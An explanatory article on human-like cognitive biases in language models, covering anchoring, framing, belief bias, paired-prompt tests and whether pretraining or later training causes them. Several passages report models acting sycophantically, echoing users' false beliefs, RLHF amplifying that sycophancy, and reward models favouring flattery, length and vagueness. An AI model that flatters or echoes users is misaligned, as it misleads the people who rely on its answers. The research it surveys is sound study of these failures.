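# Human cognitive biases in language models: where they come from, how large they are, and whether to reduce them

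## What cognitive biases are and how a language model is tested for them

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something irrelevant to the answer or by a faulty way of seeking or weighing evidence. Psychologists have described more than 180 of them in people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from mostly human writing. When researchers give them tests adapted from psychology, their answers often shift in ways that resemble human biases. Researchers disagree about why this happens, how far anyone can reduce it, and whether developers should reduce it in tools that give health information to the public.

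A cognitive bias is a systematic error, so someone who guesses badly, but too high as often as too low, is not biased. The idea goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics, simple rules that work well most of the time. They compared these rules to the way people judge distance by eye. Nearby objects usually look sharper, so people use sharpness to judge distance and overestimate it on hazy days. The error runs in a predictable direction because people keep applying the same rule. Tversky and Kahneman did not attribute such errors to wishful thinking, since several persisted when experimenters rewarded correct answers. Experienced researchers also made them when they answered from intuition.

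### Four biases in people

Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards an irrelevant number or suggestion that a person encountered beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel land on 10 and 45% in the group that saw it land on 65.

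The framing effect is a change of answer when the same facts are worded differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% of a second group did when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

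Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable when the task is to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, a person shows this bias if they accept "all birds lay eggs, sparrows lay eggs, therefore sparrows are birds" but would immediately see the flaw if the argument were about crocodiles.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who suspects a diagnosis, concentrates on the symptoms that fit it and takes positive test results as confirmation.

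Cognitive bias is different from demographic prejudice, which concerns how a model describes or treats people of a particular sex, ethnicity or religion. For example, a model can anchor on a number in a budget question that mentions no group of people. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) also distinguish cognitive biases from the gender, ethical and political biases that others had already studied at length. However, one of their thirty tests is for stereotyping. It compares a model's guesses about a group before and after the prompt names the group, so an average over all thirty tests also slightly reflects demographic prejudice.

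### Two behaviours called confirmation bias

Language-model researchers use the term "confirmation bias" for two different behaviours. Jhaveri and colleagues use it to mean that a model, when it can test its own guess, mostly picks tests that should confirm the guess. They measure this with a rule-discovery game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised for people in 1960.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, use the term differently, to mean that a model's answer leans towards the belief its user has expressed. In one of their prompts, the user claims to believe that the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees, then asks about it. If the stated belief had no influence, a user who claimed the opposite would get the same answer. They say that the term, used this way, does not imply that the model holds beliefs.

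Echoing the user is more commonly called sycophancy, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines as going too far to fit in with what the user seems to want or believe, "even at the expense of sound judgment". Sycophancy is easily confused with confirmation bias. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines a model's confirmation bias as amplifying the framing or presuppositions of a user's prompt, but supports this with experiments in which models tested their own guesses with confirming examples. A model can do that when no user has expressed an opinion, and it could in principle agree with every user and still test its own guesses rigorously. It is clearer to use "confirmation bias" for a model that favours its own hypothesis and "sycophancy" for one that echoes its user, because the two may have different causes and remedies.

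Some of what looks like sycophancy could be ordinary updating on new information, which is not always a fault. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models often shifted towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user said they believed it. When a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, the models agreed with the source more often than with the user.

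*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a user who has no confirmation bias. The paper considers a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. If the chatbot instead picks examples to fit the user's current hypothesis, the user grows increasingly confident without getting closer to the truth.

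### The stages of training

Finding where a model's biases come from largely means finding which stage of training introduced them. Malberg and colleagues name three possible sources of human bias: human text, human-written instructions and human feedback, each of which is used at a different stage.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers teach the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CogBias* that human biases pervade such writing, and suspect that a model may pick up human reasoning shortcuts along with the language.

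A base model has only been through pretraining. It continues a text, and it may or may not answer a question. Researchers can give the same tests to a base model and to the assistant built from it to see what the later training changed. A low bias score from a base model is hard to interpret, though, because a model that barely follows the question will show little effect of any kind.

Instruction tuning is usually the next step, and the first part of post-training, which is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, point out that people wrote many of these answers, including some that involve reasoning and decisions, so the examples could introduce human biases. Alternatively, the examples could merely bring out biases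 the model had already learned in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model further, towards answers that human judges preferred. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes the worry that the model learns to optimise for human approval, which people do not reserve for what is true or helpful. If judges like to hear that they are right, RLHF is an obvious possible cause of sycophancy, but it is much less obvious why it would cause anchoring.

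### The paired-prompt test

Much of the evidence comes from one experimental design. Researchers write two versions of a question that differ only in the feature they expect to cause the bias. The treatment prompt contains this feature and the control prompt doesn't. The model answers each version without seeing the other.

Itzhak and colleagues reproduce an anchoring item from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, which contains 30,000 such tests. The prompt casts the model as a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide how much of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. In the control version, the model chooses one of eleven allocation levels from 0% to 100%. The treatment version adds one question before the choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" A program supplies the number, which has no significance in the scenario.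 In another item, it is 87.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, put thirty items from this benchmark to seven models. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, he asked for ten answers to each version and compared the averages with this score:

s = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and each answer counts as the number of the option chosen, from 1 to n. An answer can move at most n − 1 steps, so dividing by n − 1 keeps s between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 if the human bias would move the answer up the scale and −1 if it would move it down, so a positive score always means a shift in the direction of the human bias.

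Suppose a model's control answers on the equipment question average 5.0 and its treatment answers average 6.6. The human shift would be upwards, so k is +1 and s = (6.6 − 5.0)/10 = 0.16. Option 1 stands for 0%, so the model has gone from allocating 40% of the equipment to 56%. Kraishan found a similar effect for anchoring, an average of +0.163 across his seven models. Although the scale ends at 1, a model that moved all the way to the anchor would score only 0.34 here, so a score of 0.16 means the answer has moved nearly half the distance to an irrelevant number.

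Scores from different papers may also be in different units. Kraishan divides the difference between the two answers by n − 1, while Malberg and colleagues divide it by the larger answer. Malberg's formula would give 0.24 for the same pair of answers.

A score of zero means that the added feature made no systematic difference. The model may have ignored the feature or answered at random. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked options at random, and its scores averaged about zero. When they ignored the sign of each shift and averaged only its size, the dummy scored 0.54, higher than all twenty real models, which scored between 0.32 and 0.41. An average that ignores direction can therefore be mostly noise, at least when each version gets only one answer.

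A negative score means the answer moved in the opposite direction from the human bias. If mentioning 74% had lowered the allocation from 40% to 24%, the score would be −0.16. That is no better than +0.16, because the answer still depends on a number that should not affect it.

A model can show bias even on a question with no known right answer, such as how much testing equipment the new protocol should get. The two prompts contain the same information about the decision, so the best answer, whatever it is, is the same for both. A model that reliably answers them differently is responding to something other than that information. Tversky and Kahneman defended this standard by saying that a change in wording should no more reverse a preference than a change in the viewer's position should reverse the relative height of two mountains.

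Consistency is a modest standard, because a model that allocated 100% of the equipment every time would get a bias score of zero. Huang and colleagues define cognitive bias more strictly, as a systematic deviation from correct answers in tasks with a computable correct answer. But in their judgment tests, including the one for anchoring, they count an answer as accurate when it matches the answer to the control prompt, so they measure consistency, as the other studies discussed here do.

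A more serious problem is that the added feature may not be irrelevant. The subjects in 1974 watched the wheel spin and could see that the number was arbitrary. The model gets no such sign, and in ordinary conversation a person who asks whether a manager would go above 74% probably has some reason for choosing that figure. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a design that addresses this problem by presenting the same numbers either as the output of a random generator or as figures from a reliable source. A sensible reader would disregard a randomly generated number but could reasonably use one from a reliable source.

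### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces the biases. Itzhak and colleagues ask whether the biases are already there after pretraining and only surface later, or whether the instruction data or chance in the training run shapes them. Other researchers suspect that some of the reported biases are artifacts of the tests.

Findings conflict on whether developers can reduce the biases, even for anchoring. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might improve their judgment. In its survey of earlier work, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports that Takenami and colleagues saw less anchoring when such models negotiated prices, while Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still showed anchoring when told to ignore the anchor. Warnings in the prompt have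 also had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that they greatly reduced the tendency to pick whichever option came first but slightly worsened performance on the judgment tests.

The remaining question is what developers should do about health communication tools, which explain health information to patients and the public or help professionals write it. A treatment with a 90% survival rate also has a 10% mortality rate, so a tool that recommends it less firmly under one description than the other has a fault that could matter to a patient. Whether to correct the tool depends partly on how the correction affects its other answers. It also depends on the tool's readers, who have the same biases and may still misjudge the risk after reading a neutrally worded answer.

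## The view that the biases come from the human text used in pretraining

The simplest explanation for these biases is that models learn them from text written by people. If human judgment errs in predictable directions, those errors form patterns in human writing, and a model that learns the patterns will predict the text better. On this view, a model can become biased even when training works as intended.

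### From biased writers to biased answers

Anchoring is one example. People who have just seen an asking price make offers too close to it, and people who have just read a forecast make similar forecasts. Many of these offers and forecasts end up in emails, forum threads and news reports, often a few lines below the number that influenced them. In a large collection of such text, estimates will be closer to the preceding numbers than the facts justify.

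During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training process penalises it for giving a low probability to the piece that actually came next. The average penalty is

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution of continuations in the human text and q is the model's distribution. H(p) measures how unpredictable the writing is, which the model cannot change. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is zero only when they match, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in human writing. If 70% of the estimates that follow a high number are too high, an ideal predictor will also produce estimates that are too high 70% of the time. When a user mentions 74% and then asks for an allocation, the model continues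 the text as people tend to.

This argument only covers biases that the text records. Someone who watched Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune and later wrote down an estimate of the share of African countries in the United Nations would probably not have mentioned the wheel. A model cannot learn the link between an anchor and an estimate from text that contains only the estimate. Framing effects should be easier to learn from text, because the wording that sways a writer often appears there too.

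Text could also make a model biased without containing any errors of judgment. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, suggest two possible origins for effects such as belief bias. A model may copy the bad inferences that people make about implausible statements. Or it may learn that most of what people write is believable, so a believable conclusion is usually a good prediction whatever argument came before it. Removing fallacious arguments from the training data would help with the first cause, but the second could remain because the rest of the text would still consist mostly of believable statements.

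### Early evidence

The first studies mainly showed a resemblance between models and people. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from the psychology literature. One was the Linda problem, which describes a woman as outspoken, bright and politically active, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but GPT-3 chose it, as people usually do. It got six of the twelve right, and people commonly make the same mistakes it made on the other six. When given gambles, it showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in people, including a framing effect.

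Binz and Schulz put little trust in the twelve problems. Many are famous, so they may well have been in GPT-3's training text, and small changes to them produced answers that no person would give. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. When Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. A model that has memorised the Linda problem and its usual wrong answer has learned that answer from human text, but not a general habit of judgment.

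Binz and Schulz also found a bias that can arise even if the people who wrote the training text don't have it. In a game of repeated choices, GPT-3 tended to pick whichever option it had already seen more often. They thought this came partly from next-word training, because a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

Lampinen and colleagues dealt with the memorisation problem by writing new test items, which they gave to people as well as models. In the later version of their paper, people and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. The researchers also used Wason's selection task, in which participants choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. People and models did better when the rule was realistic than when it was arbitrary, though the advantage was only marginally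 significant in two models. In the easiest task, completing sentences like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", believability did not significantly affect the accuracy of people or models.

Syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among syllogisms of the same type, and the models were less confident about those that took people longer. Memorised answers would not easily explain this. The two instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference from the base models, which suggests that the bias comes from pretraining. But the results fit both copying the bias from human text and learning it from text that is mostly believable. Lampinen and colleagues proposed changing the training data to find out which of its features matter.

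Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, studied a different kind of bias, in what a model keeps when it shortens a story. Psychologists test this in people with a version of the telephone game. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, for three steps in most cases. They ran five experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Like people, ChatGPT kept:

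- more information that fitted gender stereotypes than information that contradicted them
- more negative events than positive ones
- more social information, such as an affair between a student and a professor, than non-social information
- more warnings of danger than other statements about a product
- more negative, social and biologically strange details from invented myths, such as a man's beard turning into spiders, than other details.

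The effect on the share of content retained ranged from about 6 percentage points for stereotypes to about 52 for warnings of danger.

Their explanation adds a step to the inheritance argument. People prefer to repeat certain kinds of content, so generations of retelling have filled the written record with it, and the model learned from that record. However, ChatGPT had already been through post-training, so these experiments cannot show whether the preference came from pretraining or post-training. The largest effect may not be a fault. ChatGPT was summarising a report to help a friend who wanted to buy running shoes, and a good summary would keep the warning that the shoes can cause sprained ankles.

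### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning with a method they call cross-tuning. They used two base models whose training data and recipes are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's usual instruction data is Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's is Flan, which draws on more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, with a different random seed each time to vary chance factors such as the order of the examples. They then tested the twelve resulting models for 32 biases.

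They chose OLMo and T5 because the usual instruction-tuned versions had biases in opposite directions. For example, on one of the belief-bias tests, which uses valid arguments, T5 scored +0.50 and OLMo −0.32. If instruction data creates the biases, the models trained on Flan should resemble one another whatever their base. If pretraining creates them, the models built on OLMo should resemble one another whatever their instruction data. Both patterns appear in the scores, averaged here over the three seeds:

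| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |

The framing effect clearly depends on the base model. It is about 0.5 in OLMo and 0.1 in T5, whichever instruction dataset the model was then trained on. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depends instead on the instruction data. Confirmation bias is close to zero in all the models, and Itzhak and colleagues treat any score within 0.088 of zero as indistinguishable from zero.

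To compare all 32 biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a vector, which is a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then measured how well the points grouped by base model and by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance to the other models in its group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average of the scores of all the models. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and well separated, while a score of 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

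Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Itzhak and colleagues also built longer vectors, with a separate score for each of 200 scenarios per bias. On these, grouping by base model scored 0.066 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.034. When an algorithm sorted the models into two groups without any information about their training, the groups matched the two base models with only two exceptions.

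The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a very low score, since a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.25 as little sign of real groups. On average, models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. Some of this weakness is due to noise, which pushes models with the same base apart. For example, three copies of T5 trained on Flan with different seeds scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias. But the instruction data also had a real influence, since grouping by it was statistically significant on the longer vectors.

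The method of fine-tuning may have exaggerated the role of pretraining. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models achieved at least 85% of the usual improvement on a test of general knowledge, but their biases were much weaker than usual. T5 with full training on Flan scored 0.33 for anchoring, 0.50 for belief bias and 0.90 for in-group bias, while the lightly trained versions averaged 0.15, 0.10 and 0.19. If light training weakens a dataset's influence, pretraining will look more important than it is.

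Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this worry with a replication on six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had fully fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or a different set of conversations. On the longer vectors, grouping by base model scored 0.096, while grouping by instruction data scored 0.014. Six models is a small sample, and all the models in the study are old and small by current standards, with 7 or 11 billion parameters.

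Even if the base model is the main source of the biases, the human text it was trained on may not be. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, and cross-tuning cannot separate the effects of these differences. Also, if the biases were inherited from human writing, they should run in the same direction as people's, since people wrote most of the text for both models. But OLMo's belief bias on valid arguments ran in the opposite direction, whichever dataset it was tuned on.

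### Why later training might leave a bias in place

Base models often resist misleading cues that sway the assistants built from them, which seems to count against the view that the biases come from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that appears in the model's answers only after further training.

RLHF might be expected to remove such a bias, since human judges decide which answers it favours. But RLHF starts from the probabilities the model already has. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model it aims to produce, which in slightly different notation is

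p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward for that answer, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after the question about 74%, the old model is four times as likely to allocate 56% of the equipment as it is to allocate 40%. If both answers earn the same reward, the new model will still be four times as likely to choose 56%. A judge who sees only the anchored question has no obvious reason to score 56% lower than 40%.

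The reward can also carry a bias from pretraining. A reward model computes the reward, and developers make that model by training an existing language model to predict the judges' preferences. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way.

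Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical preference data. In one run with about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a Chinese model family. These differences are in values rather than errors of judgment, and a difference between two models that both learned from human text is not evidence of a shared human bias. But the result shows that a tendency from pretraining can survive a large amount of human feedback, which must be possible if the inheritance view is right.

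### Comparing languages

If the biases come from text, they might change with the language of the prompt, because different people wrote the text in each language. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave three tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 169 people, in English, Hebrew and Russian. Two tasks concern the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One was to say whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, and the other was to say whether R is more often the first or the third letter of a word. Words beginning with R come to mind more easily, but R is more often third in all three languages. The last task was a version of Wason's selection task about checking passports at an airport.

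Accuracy varied widely by language. Claude was right about "yes" and "no" 19% of the time in English and 100% in Hebrew and Russian. GPT-4o solved the passport task 85% of the time in English but only 45% in Russian.

However, the models mostly did not share the weaknesses of each language's speakers. People did best on the passport task in Russian, where GPT-4o did worst. On the question about "yes" and "no", only 19% of Russian speakers were right, while GPT-4o and Claude were right more than 90% of the time in Russian. Gemini was the exception on this question. Like people, it did much better in Hebrew than in English or Russian.

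Grander and colleagues argue that differences in training data are not a sufficient explanation, partly because they had told the models to reason and not to rely on known puzzles. This is weak evidence, because an instruction cannot stop a model from drawing on what it learned in training. The prompts are another possible explanation. The study used one prompt per language for each task, and by its word counts the right answer was "no" in English and Hebrew but "yes" in Russian. A model that leaned towards "yes" would look biased in English and accurate in Russian.

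### Changing the text itself

The most direct test would be to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, give them the same later training, and test them for anchoring, framing and other biases. Itzhak and colleagues considered this and rejected it as too expensive. No one appears to have published such an experiment, although some studies have done parts of it.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), Chan, Huang and colleagues trained small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models picked whichever country they had seen more often. Later they chose by the countries' positions in the question, and they learned to compare the actual sizes only if the training text contained enough examples. When the researchers evened out how often the text mentioned each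 country, the early preference for familiar names became much weaker. They found the same sequence in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not every phase appeared in every task and model.

This shortcut resembles the availability heuristic, and changing the text changed it. But a model could learn it even if no writer was wrong about the size of France. The training data for OLMo-2 mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, for reasons that have little to do with area. The shortcut often works because larger countries tend to get more mentions. The results from Chan and colleagues therefore support the idea that text statistics produce biases, but not the idea that models copy human mistakes.

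Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a tiny model on a million arithmetic equations and no prose, then used its internal representations to predict how people choose between gambles. These explained about 71% of the variation in one large set of human choices, compared with 21% before training. The numbers in the equations had realistic frequencies, based partly on bank records, but training on evenly spread numbers worked almost as well on this set, at 69%. Some human-like patterns may therefore come from learning to calculate approximately, which makes copying from human text less necessary as an explanation. The result doesn't rule out copying, though, because the model made no choices of its own.

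Research on demographic stereotypes, a separate subject but a useful parallel, has compared pretraining texts directly. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models favoured stereotypes more strongly when their words appeared together more often in the training text. In one model, most of this preference developed in the first 7% of pretraining. The paper also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Across five mixtures of two large text collections, the overall score on one stereotype test varied only between 61% and 63.5%, where 50% would mean no preference.

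Researchers could in principle test the same 25 models for framing or anchoring, although models with only a billion parameters might not follow the questions well enough. If cognitive biases behave like stereotypes, developers will not remove them by replacing one large collection of human writing with another, because the people who wrote both have much the same habits of judgment.

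## The view that later training creates or strengthens the biases

Other researchers think instruction tuning and RLHF create cognitive biases, or at least make weak ones much stronger. Their main evidence is that base models usually score close to zero on tests of bias, while the assistants built from them often do not.

### How judges' biases enter the reward

The judges in RLHF usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model to their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard formula that links rewards to choices:

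P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards for the two answers, and b sets how reliably judges pick the answer with the higher reward. If b is 0, judges choose at random, and if b is very large, they almost always pick the answer with the higher reward.

Suppose 80% of judges prefer the fallacious answer to the Linda problem, that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The formula gives 80% when b(rA − rB) equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so at b = 1 the fallacious answer earns a reward about 1.39 higher than the correct one. Developers who use this formula treat judges' mistakes as random noise, but a mistake that most judges share is not random and enters the reward as if it were a real preference.

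RLHF then multiplies the odds of the fallacious answer by exp(β × 1.39), where β is again the weight on the reward. At β = 1 the odds rise fourfold, so a model that used to give each answer half the time now gives the fallacious one 80% of the time, as the judges would. At β = 2 the odds rise sixteenfold and the model gives the fallacious answer 94% of the time, which makes it more biased than its judges.

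Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case for a model that agrees with a user's false belief. In slightly different notation, RLHF changes the probability of agreeing by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the probability that the model agreed before RLHF, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is large, the highest-reward answers largely determine both averages, so a few sycophantic answers with exceptional rewards can make a model more sycophantic even if answers that correct the user have higher rewards on average. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between the two kinds of answer were common and changed the models' behaviour in every setting they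 tested.

The factor p(1 − p) matters for where a bias comes from. Suppose m₁ is four times m₀. A model that agreed half the time before RLHF will agree 80% of the time afterwards, but one that agreed only 1% of the time will reach about 4%. RLHF of moderate strength can greatly amplify a tendency the model already has, but has little effect on one that is nearly absent.

Some of a reward model's biases may come from the way it learns rather than from the people who judged its training examples. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the order of the answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features such as length, jargon and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models, but −0.12 with those of people.

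There is also little direct evidence that real judges pass anchoring or the conjunction fallacy on to models. To test a way of giving biased judgments less weight, Horter and colleagues made their own preference data, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The formula shows that shared mistakes would enter the reward, but not how often judges face questions that most of them get wrong in the same way. Ordinary requests to a chatbot may seldom raise such questions.

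### Bias scores before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of base and tuned models. It tested for belief bias and two biases in choice, the certainty effect and the decoy effect. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. For example, many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second choice offers the same amounts with both probabilities divided by four. The decoy effect occurs when a product becomes more popular because the seller adds another that is worse in every way.

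The score is the share of answers with the target option in the treatment condition minus the share in the control condition. For belief bias, the control prompts contain arguments about invented things such as "zint", so the arguments are neither believable nor unbelievable. In the decoy tests, the target is the product the decoy should make more popular.

| Model | Later training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid | Belief bias, invalid | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, dearer target |
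|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
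| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias grew in all three families, though the increase in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy effect showed no clear pattern. Flan-T5 scored −0.18 when the target was the more expensive product because it already chose that product almost every time without a decoy, which left no room for an increase.

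The rise in bias from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003 fits the idea that RLHF adds to the biases. But OpenAI did not publish exactly how it trained these models, so something else may have caused the difference. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct are clearer cases because they had instruction tuning but no RLHF. They still became more biased, so judges' preferences cannot be the only cause.

Some of the low bias scores for base models are weak evidence that those models lack the bias. In the decoy tests, DaVinci picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. In the belief-bias tests, the GPT-3 models became more biased as they became more accurate, and a model that guesses at random whether an argument is valid will score zero for belief bias. Instruction tuning may have made these models good enough at the task for a bias to show.

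Itzhak and colleagues partly checked this by putting a few unrelated examples in the prompt, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to teach the base models the format. DaVinci's and T5's scores stayed low. But base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. Base Mistral had no later training, so this bias must have come from pretraining.

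Later training can also give a model biases opposite to people's. In the 2025 paper that introduced cross-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues report that base OLMo scored between 0.00 and 0.04 for the certainty effect and for belief bias on both valid and invalid arguments. The usual tuned version scored +0.53 for belief bias on invalid arguments, −0.13 for the certainty effect, and also below zero for belief bias on valid arguments. Tuning made all three effects larger, but the negative scores mean that two of them ran opposite to the human bias.

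### Doing nothing and saying no

Some of the strongest evidence that later training creates or strengthens biases concerns moral advice. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if asked, and in the other, the friend will do it unless someone objects. A model that advises doing nothing both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it be put down in the second, so its advice is inconsistent about whether the deer should be put down.

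In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to four chatbots (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1) and to 285 people chosen to represent the US population. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The chatbots were more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas and showed a stronger omission bias in the moral dilemmas.

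Much of the chatbots' altruism seems to have depended on inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. They would usually advise someone to stay in an unpleasant job that helped others, but were much less likely to advise making a change that helped others.

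A second study, with 474 people, reworded the moral dilemmas so that the same decision was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most of the models leaned towards "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". Switching between "Am I wrong to do this?" and "Am I wrong not to?" shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, according to 404 Media.

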